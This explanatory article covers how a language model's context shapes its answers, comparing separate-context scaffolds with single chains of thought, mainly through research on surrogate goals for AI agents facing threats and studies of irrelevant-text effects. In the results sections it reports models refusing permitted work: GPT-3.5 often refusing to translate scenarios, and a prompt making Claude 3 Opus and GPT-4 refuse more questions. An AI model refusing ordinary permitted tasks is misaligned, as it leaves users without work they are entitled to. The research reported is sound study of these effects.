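# Separate contexts and single chains of thought: when splitting a task keeps earlier text from influencing a model's response

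## How a language model's answer depends on its context

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next piece is, adds one piece to the end and repeats. Chat assistants, coding tools and software agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) all produce text this way. The model's context is the text it works from at a given moment. Everything in the context can affect what comes next, including the instructions, the question, a pasted document and whatever the model has already written in its reply.

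The model's own earlier writing matters most when a task has several steps. If a developer has the model do all the steps in one context, the text of the early steps is still there when the model reaches the last one. The developer can instead run the last step separately and include only the text it needs. How well this keeps unwanted text from influencing a decision depends on how the model uses its context to produce an answer.

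### Tokens and the context window

Language models operate on tokens, chunks of text that are often whole words and sometimes fragments of rarer ones. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) uses the string "abcababc" to show how byte-pair encoding, the usual method, builds its list of tokens. The most frequent neighbouring pair is "ab", so the method replaces it with a new symbol, d, which gives "dcddc". The most common pair is now "dc", and replacing it with e gives "ede". The same procedure on a large body of internet text yields a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which common words are mostly single tokens. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*.

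Every model has a maximum context length, called its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the term as all the text a model can reference while it generates a response, including the response itself. Context windows have grown from 4,096 tokens, or several pages, in one version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, to a million tokens in some Claude models in 2026. A lot of the text in the window is invisible to someone using a chat program, including the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), descriptions of any tools the model can use, the results those tools return, and the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

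### From a context to a probability distribution

Write $c$ for a context and $y$ for a possible continuation. The model assigns each continuation a probability $p(y \mid c)$, the probability of $y$ given $c$, and it does so one token at a time. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lays out the loop. The model takes the context so far and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one token, appends it to the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a continuation of $n$ tokens the probabilities multiply:

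$$p(y \mid c) = p(y_1 \mid c)\; p(y_2 \mid c, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Every factor is conditioned on all of $c$. Formally, the last token of a long reply depends on the first line of the prompt, as the first token does, and also on every earlier token in the reply.

The function $p$ stays fixed while people use the model. Training sets the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, and the model then uses the same parameters for contexts of every length and content, as Baptista and colleagues describe. If one model gives two people different replies, either their contexts differed or the replies differed by chance.

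Tokens in a language model influence each other mostly through a mechanism called attention. For each position in the text, the model computes a relevance score for each token up to that point, takes the exponential of each score, and uses the results as weights in an average. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so in standard attention every earlier token gets some weight, though it may be too small to have any practical effect. Attention has no step that removes a paragraph from the context $c$. An instruction such as "ignore the letter above" adds more text to $c$ and may well reduce the letter's effect, but it doesn't remove the letter.

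The software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives, which is called sampling. Suppose that for some context the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.7 and "no refund" 0.3. Two runs on that context then disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, even though the distribution is the same both times.

This makes single answers poor evidence about the effect of a context. If a second context lowered the probability of "refund" from 0.7 to 0.5, one run of each would still produce matching answers half the time. With ten runs of each, the gap of 20 percentage points is still smaller than its standard error (about 21 points), and it takes around a hundred runs of each for the gap to reach three standard errors. So a claim that earlier text "made no difference" to an answer has to be about $p$, the whole distribution, and a pair of matching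 answers doesn't establish it.

Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. As temperature approaches zero, the model's behaviour approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. However, Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0, so treating a commercial service as a fixed function is a useful idealisation.

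Fine-tuning is a second phase of training on additional examples. It changes the parameters, and therefore the function $p$, without adding anything to the context, so the same $c$ produces different probabilities.

### One chain of thought, or two calls

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, in the same context as the answer. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, illustrate why it helps by asking which college the first-born child of George W. Bush's successor graduated from. When told to answer in a single word, models commonly replied "Yale", which Bush and one of his daughters attended. Without that limit, ChatGPT-4 first wrote that the successor was Barack Obama and the child Malia Obama, and then answered Harvard. "Malia Obama" was already in the context when it named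 the college. If $r$ is the reasoning and $a$ the answer, the model draws $a$ from $p(a \mid c, r)$, and a good $r$ makes the right $a$ much more likely.

Chain of thought works because earlier text influences later text, but no setting blocks only the unhelpful influences.

Many current models reason this way by default, often without the developer seeing the reasoning. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, Claude Opus 5.5 answers a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant. The reply is the single letter C, but the model generated 32 tokens to produce it. Some of them were reasoning, which the service leaves out of the reply unless the developer asks for a summary.

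The alternative to one long chain is a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls a model several times and passes text between the calls. A scaffold can give each call a fresh context, meaning an input that contains no text from earlier calls except what the code passes on. The text it passes on is called the hand-off.

Fresh contexts are easy to arrange because text from an earlier call doesn't enter the context of a new one unless the developer's program sends it again or refers to it. Anthropic's interface is stateless by default, so a program has to send the full history with every request to continue a conversation. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. A chat that looks continuous to the user is a series of separate calls, each with the transcript so far attached. The program can also write earlier replies itself and send them as if the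 model had produced them.

A shop uses a language model to handle a complaint about a kettle in two steps, first summarising the complaint and then deciding on a refund. In a page-long letter, the customer says that the kettle stopped heating after five weeks, that they have shopped there for twelve years, that they are furious, and that they will leave a terrible review. The summary reads, "Kettle stopped heating after five weeks. Customer wants a full refund." Under the shop's rule, faults within 60 days qualify for a refund. When the model starts on the decision, its context contains the following:

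| Text | One context | Fresh context for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to summarise | Yes | No |
| The customer's full letter | Yes | No |
| Reasoning written before the summary | Yes, in a single chain of thought | No |
| The summary | Yes | Yes, as the hand-off |
| The refund rule and the instruction to decide | Yes | Yes |

In both arrangements, any reasoning about the refund is then added to the context. The twelve years of custom, the anger and the promised review are also in the context when the model decides in a single chain, but with separate contexts they are there only if the summary mentions them. If $s$ is the summary, $q$ is the rule and the instruction to decide, and $m$ is everything else from the first step, then the decision $d$ comes from $p(d \mid m, s, q)$ in the single chain and from $p(d \mid s, q)$ with separate contexts. In the single chain, the instruction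 to decide is also usually present from the start, so it can affect how the model writes the summary.

Making a second call doesn't by itself keep the letter out of the context, because the scaffold may send the earlier transcript along. The same thing happens less visibly when a program gives OpenAI's service only the identifier of a previous response. The service then supplies the earlier conversation, and OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens as input again. Hidden reasoning from earlier turns can also remain in the context. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep this reasoning by default, while the service removes it for earlier Opus models. Two developers with identical code could therefore have different text in the context at the refund step because they chose different models.

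### Where the practice came from

The idea of splitting thought into isolated pieces predates today's agents; the research organisation Ought presented it in May 2018 as factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving hard problems through small, "mostly context-free" contributions from agents who don't know the big picture. It has the reader imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question and being able to delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of which could delegate in turn. The thought experiment is about what such a tree of helpers could and could not work out.

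Ought wanted to train machine learning systems to deliberate, which had little to do with shielding decisions from stray text. The only concrete way it knew to do this was to record people deliberating in small, explicit steps and have the systems imitate those steps. By September 2022 it had moved to language models and had a programming library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine many model calls. In the tutorial, Ought used the word "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task, which is close to what people now call a scaffold.

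Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made isolation a goal in itself in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They had a model break a question into subquestions, then compared answering these in one running context with answering each in its own context. They were concerned that something in the original question, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, might bias the reasoning without the model mentioning it. Answering a subquestion in its own context prevents this, provided the subquestion's wording doesn't repeat the suggestion. The suggestion can still influence the final step, because the prompt that asks for the overall answer contains the original question again, along with the subquestions and their answers.

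This kind of splitting is now routine. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main agent can pass a job to a sub-agent, which starts with a "fresh, isolated context window", according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. That window doesn't include the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has already read. The main agent writes a message describing the task, and the sub-agent works from that.

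Besides the task message, most sub-agents start with a system prompt, the project's files of standing instructions, and a snapshot of the state of the code repository. One variety, the fork, gets the entire conversation, so its input is not isolated. The agent that writes the task message does so with everything in its own context, so earlier text can still influence the sub-agent through that message. The main benefit Anthropic advertises is saving space in the main conversation's context, since search results and logs from a side task stay in the sub-agent's context and only a summary comes back.

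Oesterheld and colleagues require more of the technique. Their agents face threats in bargaining and are meant to respond to a harmless substitute threat exactly as they would to the real one. Each possible decision therefore has to be as likely as it would be if the substitute had never appeared, and a shorter or tidier context doesn't ensure that. The shop could similarly want two customers with the same fault and the same summary to have the same chance of a refund, however angry their letters. When does the second arrangement, with a fresh context for the decision, ensure that the material from the first step makes no difference?

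## The argument for separate contexts: responding to surrogate threats

Oesterheld and colleagues answer this question for agents that face threats. In one of their test scenarios, ScamCo, a company known for deceptive practices, offers a restaurant owner named David a place in its online business directory for a large fee, and he declines. ScamCo then phones and threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant unless he pays. A language model acting as David's agent has to decide whether to give in.

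In another version of the phone call, ScamCo threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would have cost it. David would normally have no reason to care, but Oesterheld and colleagues want his agent to pay exactly as often as it would have paid to stop the rumours. The rumours are the default threat and the money burning is the surrogate threat. An agent that treats the two alike has a surrogate goal, which here is to stop ScamCo from burning its money.

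In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann gives the example of Alice, who fears death threats. She makes herself care as much about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as about avoiding death, hoping that extortionists will threaten to make the sphere instead. The 2017 post coined the term "surrogate goals", though Oesterheld had proposed the idea in unpublished work the year before, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

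### Why both threats need the same response

The surrogate goal helps David when he refuses to pay and ScamCo carries out its threat. He would lose customers if ScamCo spread rumours, but he loses nothing if it burns its own money. He still loses money if he gives in, and Baumann says this part of the problem needs other solutions.

ScamCo will only switch to the harmless threat of burning money if it works about as well as the rumour threat. Suppose the fee is 3,000 dollars, the rumours would cost ScamCo 1,000 dollars to spread, and ScamCo always carries out its threat when David refuses. If the agent gives in to the rumour threat half the time, the threat earns ScamCo 0.5 × 3,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 1,000 dollars on average. Threatening to burn 1,000 dollars earns the same if the agent gives in to that half the time. If the agent gave in to the burning threat only 40% of the time, ScamCo would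 earn 600 dollars and would do better to go back to rumours. At 60%, ScamCo would earn 1,400 dollars and would prefer to threaten to burn money, but David would pay more often and be a more tempting target.

Baumann calls a surrogate goal "threatener-neutral" if it leaves threats exactly as attractive as they were, and recommends getting as close to that as possible. Making threats less profitable gives threateners a reason to punish people for adopting such goals, and the punishment would harm what those people originally cared about.

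The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, makes a similar case in its 2026 research agenda. It gives surrogate goals as an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The agent only has to be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to the default one, which doesn't require broadly different preferences. If the surrogate threat is also slightly cheaper for the other side to carry out, that side will prefer it, and neither party has much reason to change its demands. If both threats cost the same, as in David's case, ScamCo has no preference between them.

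The rest of the agent's behaviour should stay as it was. ScamCo may not know about the surrogate goal, or may not believe in it, and may keep threatening to spread rumours. As long as the agent responds to those threats as it always did, David is no worse off than before. The agent also shouldn't spend David's money rescuing banknotes from a house fire. To avoid such side effects, Baumann suggests a dormant goal that becomes active only when somebody makes a threat. This requires detecting threats reliably, and Baumann expects that it will be quite difficult to tell them apart from ordinary trade.

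### Detect, translate, respond

The obvious way to give a language model a surrogate goal is to explain the goal in its instructions. Oesterheld and colleagues also built a scaffold that keeps any such explanation away from the decision. It makes up to three calls to a model, each in its own context:

| Call | Task | What the scenario text contains | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Look for a threat to burn the threatener's own money | ScamCo threatens to burn money | "Detected" |
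| Translate | Replace that threat with a more intuitive one of equal cost | ScamCo threatens to burn money | The same story, with rumours instead of burning |
| Respond | Decide whether to give in, for the user's benefit | ScamCo threatens to spread rumours | Give in or ignore |

The detection prompt has the model identify any coercive threat in the text, then check whether it involves burning money and whether that money belongs to the threatener. The threat must be to burn actual banknotes, so wasteful spending doesn't count. The prompt also includes worked examples. In one, a crime syndicate threatens to force a resident out of her home, and in another, someone asks for the national flower of Japan. In both, the correct verdict is that there is no surrogate threat. After that verdict, the agent handles the text as it would have without a surrogate goal.

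The translation prompt requires the model to rewrite the scenario so that the threatener puts the same resources into a more intuitive threat. Everything else should stay word for word, including any hints that the threatener might be bluffing. In a worked example, a bestselling author threatens to burn 500,000 dollars unless the publisher adds 300,000 dollars to the promotion budget. In the rewritten version, the author threatens to leave the publisher, also at a cost of 500,000 dollars. The rewrite omits the original's remark that the author chose burning over leaving, because it would reveal the substitution to whoever reads the text next.

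The third call uses the prompt that the agent would have received for any threat. The instructions are to maximise expected utility, work only for the user, give in to highly effective threats and ignore ineffective ones. Examples of threats to ignore include a protester's threat to stop watering their houseplants and an agent's threat to waste its own resources on useless actions.

Burning money is very close to that last example. If the surrogate threat reached the third call, the model would have explicit instructions to ignore it. Oesterheld and colleagues included these instructions because, in early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. An agent that gives in to nearly everything already treats surrogate and default threats alike, so testing a method on it can't show whether the method works. Some other models seemed inclined never to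 give in, so the researchers extended the prompt to get more varied behaviour.

### From the premises to equal behaviour

The case for this design has three premises:

1. The distribution of a model's response depends only on the text in its context.
2. The context of the third call contains neither the surrogate threat nor any talk of surrogate goals.
3. Detection and translation are perfect. The detector catches every surrogate threat and raises no false alarms, and the translator turns each surrogate scenario into the corresponding default scenario.

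It follows that the agent's response to a surrogate threat has the same distribution as its response to the default threat would have had. Let $x_s$ be the scenario with the surrogate threat, $x_d$ the scenario with the default threat, $q$ the usual instructions and $T$ the translation. The third call draws its answer $a$ from $p(a \mid q, T(x_s))$. If $T(x_s) = x_d$, then

$$p(a \mid q, T(x_s)) = p(a \mid q, x_d),$$

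because the two sides are the same function applied to the same text. The model can still reason before it answers in the third call. That reasoning also has the same distribution in both cases, since it starts from the same text.

The argument doesn't require the model to understand surrogate goals, to be good at pretending, or to respond sensibly to ordinary threats. An agent that gives in too readily when threatened with rumours will give in just as readily to the threat to burn money. If the agent would pay in 40% of runs when ScamCo threatens to spread rumours, it pays in 40% of runs when ScamCo threatens to burn money.

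The same reasoning applies to side effects. When David asks his agent about a recipe, a perfect detector finds no surrogate threat, so the agent answers from the context it would have had anyway. If a developer instead explains surrogate goals in the agent's standing instructions, that explanation is in the context every time David asks about a recipe.

Premise 3 needs a strict sense of "perfect". A translation that matches the default scenario word for word guarantees equal probabilities, but an accurate retelling in different words could shift them, and the premises don't rule that out. A close match is fairly easy in David's scenario because the background already mentions that ScamCo could spread rumours and roughly what this would cost, so the translator can reuse both details.

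The agent also has to apply its answer to the original situation. This is trivial in these experiments because the only options are giving in and not giving in, which make sense for either threat. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that real targets have more choices. Someone facing a negative advertising campaign might run a positive campaign to counter it, and it's unclear what the equivalent would be when the other side threatens only to burn its own money. In that case, even a perfect translation of the threat would leave the agent with a response it can't use.

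### Why a single chain gives no such assurance

A developer could also ask for all three steps in one chain of thought. The model would notice the surrogate threat, write out the matching default threat and then decide how to respond to that. As with the kettle complaint, the earlier text would still be in the context when the model decides. If $r$ is what the model wrote while detecting and translating, the answer comes from $p(a \mid q, x_s, r, x_d)$, and the way language models work doesn't guarantee that this equals $p(a \mid q, x_d)$.

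Oesterheld and colleagues have two reasons to expect a difference. First, an explanation of surrogate goals reads like game theory, and a model that continues text may keep writing in that style. Writers on game theory may recommend giving in more or less often than an ordinary adviser would, and a shift in either direction breaks the equality. Second, a model that has read that ScamCo will only burn its own money may be less inclined to give in, even if it has just written a version of the story with rumours in it.

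A developer could reduce the style problem by building the chain from the detection and translation prompts, which don't explain surrogate goals or why anyone would want the substitution. That chain would contain much less game theory than one that starts with a full explanation. The model's knowledge that the threat is harmless is harder to remove, because a single chain has to contain the surrogate threat to translate it. A capable model might still follow an instruction to answer as if only the translated threat existed, perhaps almost perfectly, but with a single chain the developer has to run the model to find out.

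### The experiment

Oesterheld and colleagues ran an experiment with 101 threat scenarios. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, and people reviewed them twice and corrected most. Each scenario has a default threat, a surrogate threat and a pointless threat, such as spending 100 dollars baking pineapple pizzas. An agent with a well-made surrogate goal responds to the surrogate threat as it would to the default one, and still ignores the pointless one.

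They sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gives in. They also tested for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. In 950 of these, the burning would be an accident, and in 266 somebody plans it, often as performance art. A few use the word "threat" in another sense, as when a bush fire threatens a house full of cash.

The three-step method had two main alternatives. The first was a simple prompt that explained surrogate goals, called them "a promising idea for reducing harm", and told the model to treat 1,000 burnt dollars exactly like 1,000 dollars spent on harming the user. The usual instructions followed in the same context, including the one to ignore threats that don't harm the user. The prompt gave the surrogate goal priority in any conflict, but the model still read both sets of instructions.

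The second rival method was fine-tuning, which Oesterheld and colleagues tried with GPT-3.5 in April 2024. For each method of producing training answers, they trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. In one variant, they took the model's own responses to default threats and trained it to give them to the matching surrogate threats. In effect, it learned to respond to a threat to burn money with the reasoning it would use for a threat to spread rumours. They also trained it to keep its usual responses to default threats and to refuse pointless threats. This variant worked better than training on responses that GPT-4 had written.

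There was also a version of the three-step method in which they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for the translation alone.

### Measuring a difference between two probabilities

The main measure of success is the squared difference between the probability that the model gives in to the default threat without any surrogate goal and the probability that it gives in to the surrogate threat under the method being tested. A perfect method would score zero in every scenario.

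Suppose the model gave in to the default threat in 8 of 20 runs and to the surrogate threat in 10 of 20. The observed rates are 0.4 and 0.5, and their squared difference is 0.01. Part of that gap may be due to chance. If both true probabilities were 0.45, the squared difference between the observed rates would still average about 0.025, which is the square of a gap of about 16 percentage points.

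Oesterheld and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of what chance contributes. Write $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ for the two observed rates and $n$ for the number of samples behind each. For yes-or-no responses, their estimator of the squared difference simplifies to

$$(\bar X - \bar Y)^2 - \frac{\bar X(1 - \bar X)}{n-1} - \frac{\bar Y(1 - \bar Y)}{n-1}.$$

With 8 and 10 out of 20, this gives

$$0.01 - \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{19} - \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{19} \approx 0.01 - 0.0126 - 0.0132 = -0.0158.$$

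A real squared difference can't be negative, but the estimate is negative here because the observed gap is smaller than chance alone would typically produce. For rates near one half, the estimate is positive only once the two counts differ by about four. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many repetitions, so the mean over all the scenarios is much more informative than any single value.

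Even that mean has limited precision. If the model gave in about half the time in every scenario and the method worked perfectly, the mean over 101 scenarios would have a standard error of roughly 0.0035. If the method were off by 6 percentage points in every scenario, the true mean would be 0.0036, barely one standard error from zero. The estimates are more precise when the model nearly always or nearly never gives in. So a negative result is good evidence against large differences, but it can't confirm the exact equality that the argument implies.

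### What the methods achieved

Fine-tuning and the three-step method both did much better than the simple prompt at getting the model to treat the two threats alike. The ranking was the same across the models tested.

| Method | Surrogate threats treated like default threats | Responses to default threats | Change in choices when money might burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the other two | Changed noticeably | A bit over 5 points with chain of thought, over 10 without |
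| Fine-tuning | Best | No detectable change | About 9 points |
| Three steps in separate contexts | Close second | No detectable change | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The figures in the last column are rough because they are square roots of estimated squared differences. If detection were perfect, the three-step method would cause no change in those scenarios. False alarms could explain some of the 1 to 5 points, but the uncertainty is about as large as the effect.

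The three-step method also did well across models on pointless threats, while the simple prompt was inconsistent. On tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, fine-tuning and the three-step method reduced scores slightly or not at all. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, but didn't lower the scores of GPT-4, a similarly capable model. However, it made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality.

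The default-threat results are the most relevant to separate contexts. When ScamCo threatens to spread rumours, the scenario involves no burning money, and the simple prompt includes an instruction to react to all other threats as before. The model's responses changed anyway, even though the only added text was about surrogate goals. The three-step method avoids this kind of direct influence by leaving such text out of the third context.

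The success of fine-tuning is evidence against the need for separate contexts. A fine-tuned model decides with the surrogate threat in its context, yet it matched the default behaviour at least as well as the method with separate contexts. So the surrogate threat doesn't have to distort the decision if the model has been trained to handle it. But that training changes the function $p$ itself, and only testing can show whether the new function behaves properly in other situations. When money was at risk but there was no threat, the fine-tuned models changed their choices more than the three-step method did.

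GPT-3.5 had trouble with the three-step method because it often refused to translate. It may have refused because rewriting a harmless surrogate threat as a realistic one means writing a threat of blackmail, sabotage or worse. Only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable responses, and Oesterheld and colleagues greyed out those results in their charts. A less visible failure is also possible, because the translation prompt instructs the model to return the text unchanged if it can't do the task. The surrogate threat would then go straight into the third context.

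These models all date from 2023 and 2024. Current models are far more capable and may well translate more reliably, so GPT-3.5's refusals are weak evidence about how the method would work today. It is harder to guess how current models would do with a single chain of thought. A stronger model may be better at acting as if it hadn't read something, but it may also be quicker to recognize that burning ScamCo's money can't hurt David.

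The experiment doesn't settle this for the older models either, because no condition combined detection, translation and response in one context. In an appendix, Oesterheld and colleagues say it would be interesting to know whether the three steps would work equally well as a single chain of thought, but that they chose a more fundamentally different prompt for comparison. Their closest test was a fine-tuning variant in which the model first had to determine whether it faced a surrogate threat. This variant did no better than the same training without that step.

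Unlike the three-step method, the simple prompt explains surrogate goals at length, doesn't ask for a written translation, and leaves the surrogate threat in the context. Any of these differences could account for its worse results. Oesterheld and colleagues didn't measure the advantage of separate contexts over a single chain with the same three steps, so the case for that advantage rests on the argument from the premises.

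## How descriptions and writing style in the same context change choices

Oesterheld and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting a single chain of thought, each involving a different kind of influence. One is the information that the surrogate threat is harmless, which gives the model a reason to refuse. The other is game-theoretic prose, which could change the answer by making some continuations more likely than others, even if it adds no fact about David or ScamCo.

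In principle, restating the same facts in a very different style can show whether a text's facts or its style influenced a model's answer. Any effect that remains after the rewrite comes from the facts, and any change in the answer comes from the style. Few experiments make this comparison cleanly, because it is hard to change how a text is written without changing what it conveys.

### Why style can affect an answer

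In the first and largest phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The next token depends on both the facts so far and the text's register, the kind of writing it belongs to. A blackmailed restaurant owner might pay up in a crime novel, call the police in an advice column, and refuse on principle in a paper about commitment. A model that ignored register would predict all three badly, so training rewards recognizing it.

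As an idealisation, suppose the model weighs up which kind of text $k$ it is continuing:

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_k p(k \mid c)\; p(y \mid c, k)$$

Here $p(k \mid c)$ is the probability of each kind of text $k$ given the context $c$, and $p(y \mid c, k)$ is the probability of the continuation $y$ given both the context and the kind of text. Suppose the victim gives in 60% of the time in business advice and 30% of the time in game theory papers. If the context makes business advice 95% likely and game theory 5% likely, the model gives in with probability 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.585. Adding a page of game theory that raises the probability of game theory to 50% lowers this to 0.45, although the facts of the threat are the same.

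The formula also suggests that style should matter little in two cases. If the rest of the context makes it clear that David's agent is writing a business recommendation, one technical paragraph barely changes $p(k \mid c)$. And if every kind of text would continue the same way, $k$ makes no difference. Style should have the most influence on open questions with several acceptable answers.

Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why even strong models often gave in to pointless threats. If someone in ordinary text threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread unless they are given 100 dollars, they probably have reason to think the other person wants to prevent this. So it is fairly reasonable to predict that the victim pays, even though the threat looks absurd. This is a conjecture about the training data, which Oesterheld and colleagues didn't examine.

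Chat models are then trained further on examples of good replies and on feedback that rewards some replies over others. This makes a helpful assistant's answer the likely continuation of almost any context, so a question that sounds like a crime novel no longer tends to produce more of the novel. The training should remove the largest effects of writing style, but smaller ones can remain, because developers would have to reward equivalent answers to differently worded prompts to train them away directly. Further training can also create new effects if one style keeps appearing with one kind of answer.

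### Which influences the designer wants to exclude

Most influence from earlier text is welcome. If the customer's letter says that the kettle gave off sparks, the shop wants this to affect the decision, and David's agent should consider signs that ScamCo is bluffing. Influence is a problem only when the designer has decided that some part of the context shouldn't affect the response.

The surrogate threat is harmless. That fact is relevant, and David would certainly use it if he were deciding for himself, but Oesterheld and colleagues want the agent to disregard it because the bargaining strategy depends on that. They compare this with fairness, where a model should respond the same way to analogous applicants from different groups even if it can tell the groups apart. A model that refuses to pay because burnt money can't hurt David is reasoning well by ordinary standards, so general improvements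 in reasoning won't necessarily stop it from refusing.

Hardly anyone wants a model's decision to depend on style for its own sake, so developers have a reason to reduce that dependence. But style can be hard to separate from information. An angry tone may be a sign that a customer will post a bad review, and a user's suggested answer is weak evidence about the truth as well as a cue to agree.

### Names and stories in a game about sharing

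The public goods game is convenient for testing how a description affects choices, because researchers can change the description without changing the payoffs. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pool. The researchers multiply the pool by a fixed factor and divide it equally among the players. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own money.

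In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) had agents running on GPT-4o mini play this game in groups of four. Each agent started with 20 dollars, and the pool was multiplied by 1.6, so each dollar an agent contributed returned 40 cents to it. In each group, two agents read that the game was called the "Teamwork Game" and two read that it was called the "Taxation Game". In the first of five rounds, the "Teamwork" agents contributed 75% of their money and the "Taxation" agents 30%. In an earlier experiment with people, the same two names had led to contributions of about 60% and 40%.

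The name doesn't change what a dollar earns, but it gives players some information. A player in a "Teamwork Game" might reasonably expect the others to be generous, or think the organiser wants generosity. So the result shows that a few words can have a large effect on a choice with fixed payoffs, but not that style alone caused the effect.

By the fifth round the gap had shrunk from 45 percentage points to 10, with contributions of 55% and 45%. Sreedhar and colleagues compare this to experiments in which such cues affect people less over time. There are also simpler explanations. After four rounds the agents had a record of results to go on, and because agents given different names for the game were playing together, their behaviour could have converged.

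Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, used stories instead of names. Their agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B and played five rounds in groups of four, with 10 tokens of play money per round and a pool multiplied by 1.5. At the start, each agent read that its behaviour was influenced by a bedtime story its mother had told it every night. Eight stories were about cooperation, such as one about a giant turnip. Of the four control conditions, two used nonsensical stories, one instructed the agent to maximise its own reward, and one gave no instruction about behaviour.

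When all four agents had the same story, over 100 games per story, they contributed more with cooperative stories than with nonsense stories or the instruction to be selfish. The ranking of the stories stayed roughly the same in groups of 16 and 32. It also held when one of the four agents always contributed nothing, though contributions fell overall.

When the researchers gave each agent a random story, the agents with the selfish instruction earned the most. The rules of the game would produce this result even if every story influenced its reader as before, though Großmann and colleagues describe it as a reversal of the effect. If all four agents contribute everything, each ends the round with 15 tokens. If one keeps its 10 tokens and the other three contribute everything, the pool grows to 45 and each agent gets 11.25 back, so the selfish agent ends up with 21.25 and the others with 11.25.

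These stories are more explicit than anything that would normally carry over into David's agent's decision. The prompt states that the story influences the agent's behaviour, which is close to an instruction to act on its moral. Großmann and colleagues note that the cooperative stories contain many words about teamwork and may resemble texts from the training data. They also acknowledge that they didn't control for the stories' emotional tone or complexity, and they don't claim that the model is primed the way a person might be.

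### Stories that should make no difference

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short texts and 30 images unrelated to the moral choices they gave models. A third were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A text might describe a nice picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which could excuse someone from their usual duties. In one set of tests, the model read one of these texts, then the word "Later", and then a moral choice between two actions.

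Shaw and colleagues tested three small models, each with three or four billion parameters, and the larger GPT-4.1. They calculated the probability of each action from the model's raw outputs, so the shifts they report don't come from sampling only a few answers. They also swapped the order of the two options and averaged the results.

In dilemmas where both actions break some moral rule, the texts changed the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, the probabilities changed less for most models. Llama 3.2 3B was the exception, however, and its probability of choosing the right action fell by about 30 points after an unpleasant text.

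At least 20 of Llama's 30 points must have come from reading any irrelevant text, rather than from unpleasant text making the model callous. Across the models, unpleasant texts lowered the probability of the right action by at most about 9 points more than neutral ones did. An experiment that compared unpleasant texts only with no text would have greatly overstated the effect of the unpleasantness.

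In another test, the content of the irrelevant text clearly mattered. The models judged 500 everyday actions as good, acceptable or wrong, with the irrelevant text placed in the system prompt. With unpleasant texts, Gemma 3 4B's probability of answering "wrong" was about 48 percentage points higher than with no text, and about 53 points higher than with neutral texts. Placing the text in the system prompt may have contributed, because models are trained to treat the system prompt as instructions to apply. When the models judged longer stories about personal conflicts from an internet forum, the texts still changed the verdicts, but in no consistent direction.

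Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and for Gemma and Llama the effect grew. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering didn't help much either. In one case, after reading irrelevant text about an untidy roommate, the model wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood". It treated the text as evidence about a character and predicted what such a person would do, as if continuing a story, when it should have judged whether the person should help an accident victim.

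GPT-4.1 was affected less than the small models, which are far weaker than anything a developer would now choose for negotiations. But choosing a larger model isn't a dependable fix, because larger models were only slightly less sensitive overall, and in some families a larger model was more sensitive than a smaller one. Shaw and colleagues suggest gathering facts separately from making the decision and cutting the prompt down to the core facts. The shop does essentially this when it decides on a refund from a summary.

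### Asking for the same answer in a different format

Changing the requested answer format is about as close as one can get to changing register alone. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked 44 models 31 simple questions, such as "Name a tree." The ordinary version ended with a request to reply in one word. Another version asked for the word in JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. All valid answers were equally good, so the format gave no reason to prefer any of them. Parikh asked each question four times per model and format.

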